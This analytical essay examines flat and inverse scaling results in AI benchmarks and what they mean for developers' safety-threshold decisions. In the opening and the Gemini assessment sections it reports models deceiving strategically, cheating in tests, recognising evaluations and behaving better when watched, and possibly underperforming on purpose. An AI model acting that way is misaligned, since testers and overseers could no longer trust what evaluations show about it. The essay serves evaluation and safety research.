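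Outside testers also found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. This is a sound way to combine the two kinds of evidence, but the conclusion depends entirely on the ability tests. The model is also now a year old, so these results are weak evidence about its successors.

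### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Shi and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models recognized evaluations 16% more often and larger models changed their behavior substantially more. Measured misbehavior could therefore fall with model size even if actual misbehavior stayed flat. Suppose every model cheats in 30% of runs when it takes the task to be real and in 5% when it recognizes a test. A small model that recognizes 10% of tests would have a measured rate of 27.5%, and a large one that recognizes 80% would have a rate of 10%, although both would cheat equally often in real use.

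Recognizing a test can also raise the rate, if the model decides that nothing real is at stake and treats the scenario as a game. Testers can compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. But silence isn't strong evidence that a model failed to notice the test, since AISI found that models often didn't discuss their cheating in their written reasoning.

Tests of ability have a similar problem, even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming. In a situational awareness test with a faulty calculator, Gemini 3 Pro noted that in "these environments" the scoring might require using an odd tool. A model that reasons this way may fail because it guessed wrong about what the testers want. Google searched the transcripts for deliberate underperformance and found none, but it did find several transcripts in which the model clearly knew that its environment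 was artificial.

### Which findings bear on ability

| Evidence | Trend with size or capability | Does it bear on the ability to deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| DecepEval | Differs between kinds of task | No, it measures how often models mislead |
| MASK | Larger models no more honest | No, it measures honesty under pressure |
| Chains of contacts | Weak fall | No, and it may mostly measure logic |
| AISI's cheating rates | No clear trend | No, it measures detected attempts |
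| False-belief and simple deception tasks | Rose, then reached the ceiling | Yes, but only for simple deception |
| Social deduction games | Rose | Yes, against other AI models |
| Stealth and situational awareness tests | Flat between two generations | Yes, but with very few tests |

The answers in the last column are about trends. A single result from the first four rows can still establish a minimum level of ability, since a model that gets a false report past a careful checker is clearly able to do so, but a low rate doesn't establish a maximum.

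Most of the flat or falling curves therefore measure willingness, and two of the three kinds of evidence about ability show a rise. There is no deception study designed like the best persuasion experiments. Such a study would use models of several sizes with the same post-training, instruct all of them to deceive, and measure how often they fool human listeners who have a real incentive to catch a lie.

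## Reasoning tasks on which larger models did no better

Researchers have reported flat results on reasoning tests since at least 2020, and we can now interpret many of those results by looking at how later models performed.

### Word in Context

Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one pair, trash lies on the bed of a river and a glass of water stands next to a bed, so the answer is no. Guessing scores 50%. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported that its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.4%. With 1,400 test questions, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 52%, so noise could have masked only a small improvement over guessing. They tried several ways of phrasing the task, and none worked well.

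Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, while this task involves looking back and comparing two passages. They suggested training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides of each word. BERT, a much smaller model of that kind, scored about 70% after training on the task.

But PaLM, which also works from left to right, rose above chance without the change of design. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) places the jump between PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, and its 540-billion-parameter version, which took about eight times as much. The larger version scored just over 60%, well below people's roughly 80%.

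GPT-3 was therefore at the floor, and less than ten times as much compute was enough to rise above it. There was already reason to doubt the design explanation, which could be tested much more cheaply by training small models than by waiting for PaLM. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained small left-to-right models on a collection of language tests that includes Word in Context, and the models did about as well overall as BERT models of the same size.

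### ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles tasks unlike any it has seen. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one easy task, the rule turns every area enclosed by green cells yellow. People need about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

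On the ARC-AGI benchmark, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although GPT-4o took more than a hundred times as much compute to train, by outside estimates. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules had scored about 20% in 2020, so computers could already solve some of the tasks.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute. Chollet argued that earlier models could only retrieve procedures they had learned, while o3 could search for a new combination of them, though he acknowledged that the details were speculation. The broader point, that progress on the test depended on this kind of reasoning rather than on model size, has held up, since base models without such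 reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

It is less certain how much of the jump came from reasoning. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice tasks, and the ARC Prize Foundation had not tested a version without that training. A similar doubt applies to later models. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's standard numbering of colors, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data, even though the test questions are private.

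ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, which take people about 300 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%.

These entries had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed 176-billion-parameter model. Separate agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard. Parameter count is a weak guide to performance on this test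 when the methods differ so much.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions or a stated goal. In one, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found both the turning action and the dipping action by its sixth step, but it never combined them. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and didn't learn from the levels they won. The scoring also gave little credit for partial success. In another game, Opus 4.7 correctly understood how the first level worked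 and cleared it, but earned 0.15%.

By July, it was clear that the testing software was causing part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew long. Without access to its earlier plans, a model will appear unable to learn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

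Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every user and weren't designed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But the settings can't account for all of the progress, because without them OpenAI's models still went from 0.4% to 7.8% in one generation, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for four levels of reasoning effort:

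| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Scores rise steeply with effort in the standard setup but are flat in the other because they are already at the ceiling. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize described Astra as turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, which is close to what it had found earlier models could not do.

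By December, the versions stood as follows:

| Version | Early result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3 | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% for the 2025 contest winner | 91.25% for the 2026 contest winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Below 1% for all leading models | 81.2% in the standard setup (Claude Fable 5.2) and 100% with preserved reasoning (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-4 | Not yet released | Planned for early 2027 |

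### Scores that fell as models grew

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, with prizes of up to $100,000. The organizers gave 11 tasks the smallest prize and awarded no larger prizes.

One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, describes bets. In a typical item, a man has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and wins, and the model has to judge whether he made the right decision. He didn't, because the bet loses about $819 on average. But the prompt first shows several examples in which good decisions happened to turn out well and bad ones badly. A model can learn from this pattern to judge by the outcome, and larger models are better at spotting patterns.

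The organizers traced the falling scores to four causes: misleading examples like these, memorized phrases that override instructions, imitation of bad reasoning in the training data, and easier tasks that distract from the real one. Another winning task asks models to give a well-known saying a different last word, but they tend to give the usual one.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. When the prompt included one worked example, scores no longer fell throughout on any task. GPT-4 later got essentially every Hindsight Neglect question right.

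A distracting task can produce this shape without any loss of ability. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A small model guesses and scores 50%. A medium-sized model can solve questions the small one can't, but it scores only 20% because the distraction misleads it on 70% of questions, and it solves 10% and guesses the rest. A large model is misled on 20%, solves 70% and guesses the rest, so it scores 75%.

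The choice of questions can exaggerate such trends. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Many of its questions were selected because a GPT-3 model had got them wrong. GPT-3 models stayed at chance at every size, while the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above chance. Some of that difference is probably because the questions weren't selected based on Gopher's errors.

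### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is the clearest case in which model size barely mattered. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a fictional composer's name followed by a description of their work. The models learned to answer questions that kept this order, but they almost never answered correctly when the order was reversed, whatever their size.

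Berglund and colleagues also checked for hidden progress by measuring the probability that the models gave to the correct name, which was no higher than for a random name. The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, however, so they were able to make the logical inference.

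Berglund and colleagues suggested that learning to predict B after A changes what the model stores about A but not what it stores about B. If so, a different way of training should help more than a larger model, and later experiments support this. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with the order of words or phrases reversed but names kept intact. These models did much better on reversed questions.

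Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, it produced the next line 51.8% of the time and the previous line 45.6% of the time. GPT-4o, a larger model, did better on the next line (82.7%) but worse on the previous line (34.3%).

New training methods can remove most of the effect, but leading models may still have it, since developers rarely disclose enough about their training to show whether they use these methods. A reasoning model may also get around the problem by listing possible celebrities and recalling each one's parents. This would raise its score even though the fact was still stored in only one direction.

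### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began using fewer tokens for reasoning, even though they were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a basic limit on their ability to reason through complex problems.

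With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, and one illegal move fails the whole attempt. If errors are independent, the success rate depends on the error rate per move like this:

| Disks | Moves | One error in 100 moves | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

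Every column ends in what looks like a collapse. A model that makes a tenth as many errors gets only about three disks further, so even a large improvement would only shift the collapse to a higher number of disks.

Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Claude Opus and partly as a joke. Lawsen pointed out that long solutions could not fit within the models' output limits, and that the outputs sometimes included a note that the list of moves was being cut short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the solution, several models succeeded with 15 disks. The program appears in many textbooks, so this success is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem.

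The output limit doesn't explain the whole collapse either. Models were already failing at around 10 disks, where a solution takes some 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, well within the 64,000 available.

Lawsen's other objection settled the matter for one puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models got zero on versions that can't be solved. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the tests with only solvable versions, and models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, the models still struggled at about eight disks even when they could work in smaller steps, so Apple had been partly right about that puzzle.

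Meyerson and colleagues (2025) later reduced the remaining weakness in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by making a separate request for each move and taking repeated votes on the answer. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompt explained the strategy, so the model had to carry out a plan but not find one. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had fallen short at carrying out a plan, since giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

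### When longer reasoning lowers scores

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one simple task, the model reads that a person has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability that the apple is a certain variety, and has to say how many fruits there are. With longer reasoning, Claude models were more likely to work the probability into their answer. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better, but they were more likely to mistake a question for a famous problem it resembled.

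In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With short reasoning, they sensibly relied on hours of study. With longer reasoning, they gave more weight to less useful clues such as sleep and stress. Including a few examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. They asked models to think more or less, and they also let models choose how long to think, then compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The second method can mislead because confusion may cause a model to think for longer. The first method mostly avoids this problem.

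A falling curve of this kind suggests poor elicitation. It can't show a limit on what the model can do, because the same model has already answered correctly with less reasoning. Testers can address the problem by trying several reasoning lengths.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) found that as models reason for longer, more of their error comes from inconsistency between attempts and less from repeating the same mistake. When that is true, combining several attempts should help.

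The evidence from 2026 models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose with effort in the standard setup, and the cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum effort because the model finished the games in fewer actions. But Li and colleagues found that agents often did worse when made to keep working. Neither study used questions with planted distractions, so neither shows whether newer models still have the original problem.

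### Tasks that are still flat

Current examples are harder to find, partly because developers have little reason to publicize them. HealthBench may be one, since newer models did no better than older ones in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, though the grader's limits may explain that result. Models have also done badly at designing new AI evaluations. METR found that none of their designs was useful, but this doesn't show whether performance improves with model size.

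ARC-AGI's designers expect models to struggle next with inventing new ideas. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will test this, and that the organizers distinguish it from working through problems someone has already stated formally, citing the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the latter. This remains a prediction until the test exists, and the same organization's explanation of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 held up for only a few months.

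### The cases together

| Case | Explanation at the time | What happened next | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context | Left-to-right design | A larger model of the same design rose above chance | Floor |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Models can't adapt to new tasks | Models that reason before answering scored above 75% | Wrong axis |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Models don't learn the rules of a game | Better models and preserved reasoning took scores to 100% | Floor and under-elicited models |
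| Inverse Scaling Prize | Distracting tasks and misleading examples | Six of 11 curves turned upward and four kept falling | Mixed, with distraction that larger models often overcame |
| Reversal curse | Training in one direction | Other training methods greatly reduced it | Wrong axis |
| Tower of Hanoi | A basic limit on reasoning | Separate requests and voting solved 20 disks | Under-elicited models and all-or-nothing scoring |
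| River Crossing | A basic limit on reasoning | Models solved the versions that have a solution | Faulty test |
| Longer reasoning | Distraction and overthinking | Not settled for newer models | Under-elicited models |

None of these cases is best read as a lasting plateau, but that doesn't justify putting the chance of one near zero. These failures attract effort because they are well known. The 2026 ARC contests drew 8,466 teams and paid out nearly $1 million. A dull task on which models fail just as badly gets no prize and no engineers looking for a better setup.

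Selective reporting adds to the bias. Suppose 100 tasks have flat curves and half of them later rise. If researchers write about 40% of those that rise and 10% of those that stay flat, readers will hear of 20 rises and 5 failures. They will think that 80% of flat curves later rise, when the true figure is 50%.

A fair estimate of how often flat curves last would start from a list of flat tasks made before anyone knew whether later models would do better on them. Wei and colleagues published something close to such a list in 2022, when they identified dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Running today's models on every task in that list, including the obscure ones, would give a much better estimate.

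## What a flat result supports in a decision about a safety threshold

Nobody has yet estimated how often flat curves last, so developers have to decide about safeguards without knowing this. How much a flat result should influence their decision depends on what else they know.

### The inability argument

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm has five premises:

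1. Causing the harm by a known route takes at least a certain level of ability.
2. The test measures that ability.
3. The model's score is below that level by more than the likely error.
4. The testers got about as much out of the model as a realistic attacker would.
5. Nothing that happens before the next test will raise the ability past that level.

None of these premises is about whether the curve is flat. A flat curve supports the third premise only when combined with a good measurement of an older model. If testers have established that last year's model was at least 12 points below the threshold, and the confidence interval for this year's improvement runs from −2 to 4 points, then the new model is at least 8 points below the threshold. Without the measurement of the older model, the comparison would not be evidence that either model was below the threshold.

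A flat curve is more directly relevant to the fifth premise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a "safety buffer" between the alert threshold and the critical level. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Evidence that ability rises slowly supports this assumption.

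A flat curve can also cast doubt on the fourth premise, because an unexpected lack of progress may mean that the testers tested the newer model badly. Google acknowledges in its framework that other people may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than Google puts into assessing it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any outside group to try much harder than it does.

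### How far a flat result should lower the risk estimate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is over a threshold. If the model is not over it, the test has a 95% chance of giving a flat result. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is over the threshold after a flat result is

$$P(\text{over}\mid\text{flat})=\frac{0.10\,q}{0.10\,q+0.90\times0.95}$$

where $q$ is the chance of a flat result if the model is over the threshold. With a weak test that would be flat 60% of the time anyway, the developer's estimate falls only from 10% to 6.6%. With a strong test, for which $q$ is 5%, it falls to 0.6%.

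The starting estimate matters as much as the test:

| Estimate before the test | After a flat result on the weak test | After a flat result on the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 39% | 5% |

A value of 60% for $q$ is quite plausible. Suppose that in a fifth of the cases where the new model is over the threshold, its predecessor was over it too and the curve really is flat. In the other cases ability has risen, but the study is small and misses the rise about half the time. Together these give

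$$q = 0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.51\approx0.60$$

Even if the study detected every rise, $q$ would still be 19%, and a flat result would leave a 2.2% chance that the model was over the threshold. A better comparison between the two models can't lower that chance further, because it can't show that both are over. To lower it to 0.6%, the developer has to measure how close the model is to the threshold.

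Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats would miss the capability for different reasons. Five independent flat results would reduce the 10% to about 1.1%. But if all five tests used the same poor prompts, the estimate should stay close to 6.6%.

How low the estimate needs to be depends on how large the harm is compared with the burden of the safeguards. If safeguards would prevent a harm 50 times as great as the burden of applying them, they are worth applying whenever the chance of being over the threshold is above 2%. The developer would then still have a reason to apply them after the weak test, but not after the strong one.

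### What each reading permits

If the data are too noisy to show a rise, the developer needs more participants, questions or models. Until it has them, the comparison between models shouldn't affect the decision. The scores themselves may still show that a model is well below the threshold, as they did for the invented skill A.

When scores are at a test's ceiling, the developer needs a harder test. If even the hardest questions are easier than what the threshold requires, a perfect score doesn't show whether the model is over the threshold, and the developer should treat the model as possibly over it until the harder test is ready. Scores at the floor are reassuring only if the test includes tasks no harder than the threshold requires, because a model that fails a task harder than anything an attacker needs to do could still be dangerous.

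Evaluators should test an under-elicited model with better prompts, tools and training before claiming that it lacks an ability. If the decision can't wait, the developer can add a margin to the model's score, based on how much improved methods raised its previous models' scores in the months after release.

When a factor other than scale drives a skill, the developer should track that factor. For persuasion, that means retesting after every substantial change in post-training, even if the model's size stays the same. Released models also matter, because anyone who has downloaded one can give it the new kind of training. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer therefore has to ask what the model could do after other people train it further.

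Evaluators can claim that a model is unable to do a task only when a plateau is well supported. They should date the claim and limit it to the model and conditions tested, because the evidence can't show that models in general are unable to do the task. For example, they might state that a particular version of a model, with web search, 10 million tokens per attempt and fine-tuning on 500 good examples, scored at least 15 points below the threshold in December 2026. That claim might expire in June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model's post-training.

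### When the curve is flat above the threshold

If a plateau lies above the threshold, it doesn't justify leaving safeguards as they are. For the invented skill B, the developer would need safeguards on every model, including the smallest. It should also check whether models it released years ago have the same ability.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more inference compute. The model showed no sign of greater ability with Deep Think, even at high levels of inference compute. But it had already reached the alert threshold without Deep Think, so the flat result did not justify relaxing the safeguards, and the company kept them in place.

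A flat curve above the threshold also complicates reasoning about marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds beyond what people can already do. Google considers whether other companies' public models are equally capable and less well protected. If they are, it may judge that releasing its own model adds little risk. This is sensible for one company in isolation, but if five companies offered equally manipulative models, each could correctly argue that a user it turned away would go to one of the other four. If all five reasoned this way, none would apply safeguards. When ability depends little on scale, small developers can match large ones, so many companies can be in this position at once. Google acknowledges that some safeguards have much less social value if the rest of the industry doesn't adopt them.

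### The Gemini 3 Pro decisions

Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest case of a developer reporting a flat result as part of a safety decision. The company added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and published the assessment two months later (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The main test was an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of an assigned position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured how far people's opinions moved and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

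On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a significantly larger effect than the flashcards. Google found no significant difference between the two models and reported that the results were not near the alert threshold. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, with or without instructions to persuade. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and Google bases decisions about the critical level mainly on effectiveness.

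The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that they were equally manipulative. Suppose about half of the people who talked to a chatbot changed their view. Even if 421 people talked to each model, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 10 percentage points in that share. If the 421 people were split evenly between the models, the difference would have to be at least about 14 points.

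The comparison with the threshold could be much stronger, depending on where the threshold is. Google later gave 3.6 as the highest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro, meaning the odds of a person changing their view were 3.6 times as high after talking with the model as after reading the flashcards. If 25% of flashcard readers changed their view, about 55% of chatbot users would have. With those shares and 421 chatbot users, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.5 to 5.3. This would comfortably rule out a threshold of 10, but not one of 5. The model card that gives the odds ratio doesn't give the alert threshold, so readers can't check how far below it the result was.

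Google made a similar decision about stealth and situational awareness. It argued that to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as the best humans'. Gemini 3 Pro passed few of the relevant tests. But when Google explained why the model was below the critical level, it first wrote that the model "does not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores", and then that it lacked the necessary abilities. The first reason supports that conclusion only if Gemini 2.5 Pro was already known to be safely below the level.

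Looking at all five areas together makes it easier to see which kind of evidence decided the matter:

| Area | Gemini 3 Pro compared with earlier models | Position relative to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No significant difference in effect | Not near the alert threshold |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Similar overall, with some gains | Below the critical level |
| AI research | Better | Well below the alert threshold |
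| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Better on some tests, unchanged on another | Below the alert threshold |
| Hacking | Much better | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level |

Google concluded in every row that the model had not reached the critical level, although the trends ranged from flat to steep. It therefore based its decisions on the model's level of capability rather than the trend. Google's rules would have led to the same result if Gemini 3 Pro had been significantly more manipulative than its predecessor but still far from the alert threshold.

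The thresholds can also change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level, although further analysis did. Google then revised its framework to focus more on the harm a model would add in the real world. Gemini 3 Pro later scored significantly higher on a set of biology tests but did not reach the alert threshold. The revision may well have been an improvement, but it means that nobody can tell whether risk rose or fell just from which models reached the threshold.

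### How the flat results held up in 2026

One of the flat results from November 2025, on situational awareness, lasted about three months. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind still placed it below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were inconsistent. A developer that had relied on the lack of progress would have had to revise its argument. If it had relied on the distance to the threshold instead, it would only have had to measure that distance again.

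The manipulation result was more stable, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio was also 3.6. This is weaker evidence of a flat curve than it may seem, because the highest of several measures can stay the same while the others change. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where a human-written solution scores 1. But the threshold concerns replacing whole teams of researchers, and Google judged the model to be below even the alert threshold.

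In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) again reported manipulation below the alert threshold, but added that test conditions may not bring out a model's full abilities and that malicious users could operate at a large scale. These caveats cast doubt on the fourth and first premises of the inability argument. A campaign could do severe harm through a million moderately persuasive conversations, and a test of single conversations can't measure that.

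The same model performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on stealth and better on situational awareness. It could detect that it was in a test environment but couldn't get around the restrictions. Stealth scores have therefore stayed roughly flat from Gemini 2.5 through three later releases, which makes a plateau more plausible than it was in 2025, although there are still very few tests. For weapons, Google DeepMind wrote that it could rule out the critical level "with reasonable confidence". The model had reached the alert threshold, because some experts got accurate and usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios tested.

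In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. Google's acceleration threshold applies when AI has made progress substantially faster than it was historically. A benchmark on which the newest model scores no better than the last would be poor evidence of whether that has happened, because people could be using both models to speed up their research. Google also assessed whether the model had recognized its weapons tests or deliberately underperformed on them, and stated the main assumptions behind its assessment of the risk of losing control of the model.

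### What Google's current rules require

In the current version of its framework, from April 2026, Google still calls the manipulation level exploratory and describes research on severe harm from manipulation as "nascent". A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add severe harm. The definition gives no number, and an average change of opinion in a single study is only loosely related to it. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that reach this level, because the harm would unfold fairly slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

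The level of stealth and situational awareness that Google classed as critical in 2025 is now in a lower tier, "tracked", which covers significant but not necessarily severe harm. Google can also accept the risk from a model at this level if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A flat ability curve would have no bearing on that argument about propensities. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the framework went through four editions in 23 months.

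The rules for retesting have a gap that matters particularly for flat curves. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or clearly better performance, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To look for such changes, it considers the version's size and general benchmark scores, among other things. According to Rijo, versions from the same foundational training run count as the same model.

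That works well for a skill that rises and falls with general ability, but badly for persuasion, where an update to GPT-4o raised the effect on opinion by 3.5 points with no apparent change in the model's size. Under Google's rules, an update like that would count as a new version of an existing model, and its general benchmark scores might not show an important change. Google may also run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. It would make sense to require these shorter tests after every major round of post-training for any skill whose curve is flat against general capability.

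### OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Union

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, it cited the criteria in its revised Preparedness Framework rather than the flat curves. Under that framework, the company tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It chose to address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

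OpenAI's earlier assessment had put GPT-4o at the lower edge of the medium risk category for persuasion, so the case for handling persuasion outside its safety framework is not an argument that the model is unable to persuade. A company can reasonably decide that persuasion does its harm gradually and needs different safeguards. But that decision should be judged by whether those safeguards work, and a flat scaling curve is not evidence for or against it. The decision also means that a future jump in persuasiveness wouldn't automatically trigger the framework's requirements.

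In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give serious help to people trying to make weapons. It had not concluded that the model was over the threshold. Under this kind of rule, a developer has to show that a model is below the threshold before it can go without the safeguards, so an inconclusive test leads to more protection. If safeguards were required only after a test showed that the model was over the threshold, a developer could avoid them by running small studies.

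Anthropic made that decision under an earlier version of its policy. The current version adds risk reports, which the company plans to publish every three to six months. In them, Anthropic has to argue that the overall risk is acceptable, so it must address any ability it can't rule out, along with the safeguards and the model's inclinations. The regular schedule is useful because it makes the company revisit old claims that a model can't do something, even if nothing has obviously changed.

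The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks, which are harmful manipulation, weapons, hacking and loss of control. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers persuasion and deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI has signed the code, so it still has to assess this risk for the models the code covers, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

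The code also requires developers to use elicitation methods that keep the risk of under-elicitation low, including fine-tuning, suitable tools and enough inference compute. Their elicitation must match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve, and they must guard against models that deceive the testers. A flat result from a single prompt and a small token budget would not meet that standard. The code also requires a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it lets them determine its size.

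### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risks, and California's law on frontier AI applies to models above $10^{26}$. These rules work best if dangerous abilities rise with compute, because they miss small models whose dangerous abilities match those of large ones.

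In the persuasion experiments, for example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. By outside estimates of compute, a rule that starts at $10^{26}$ FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 but missed that version of GPT-4o.

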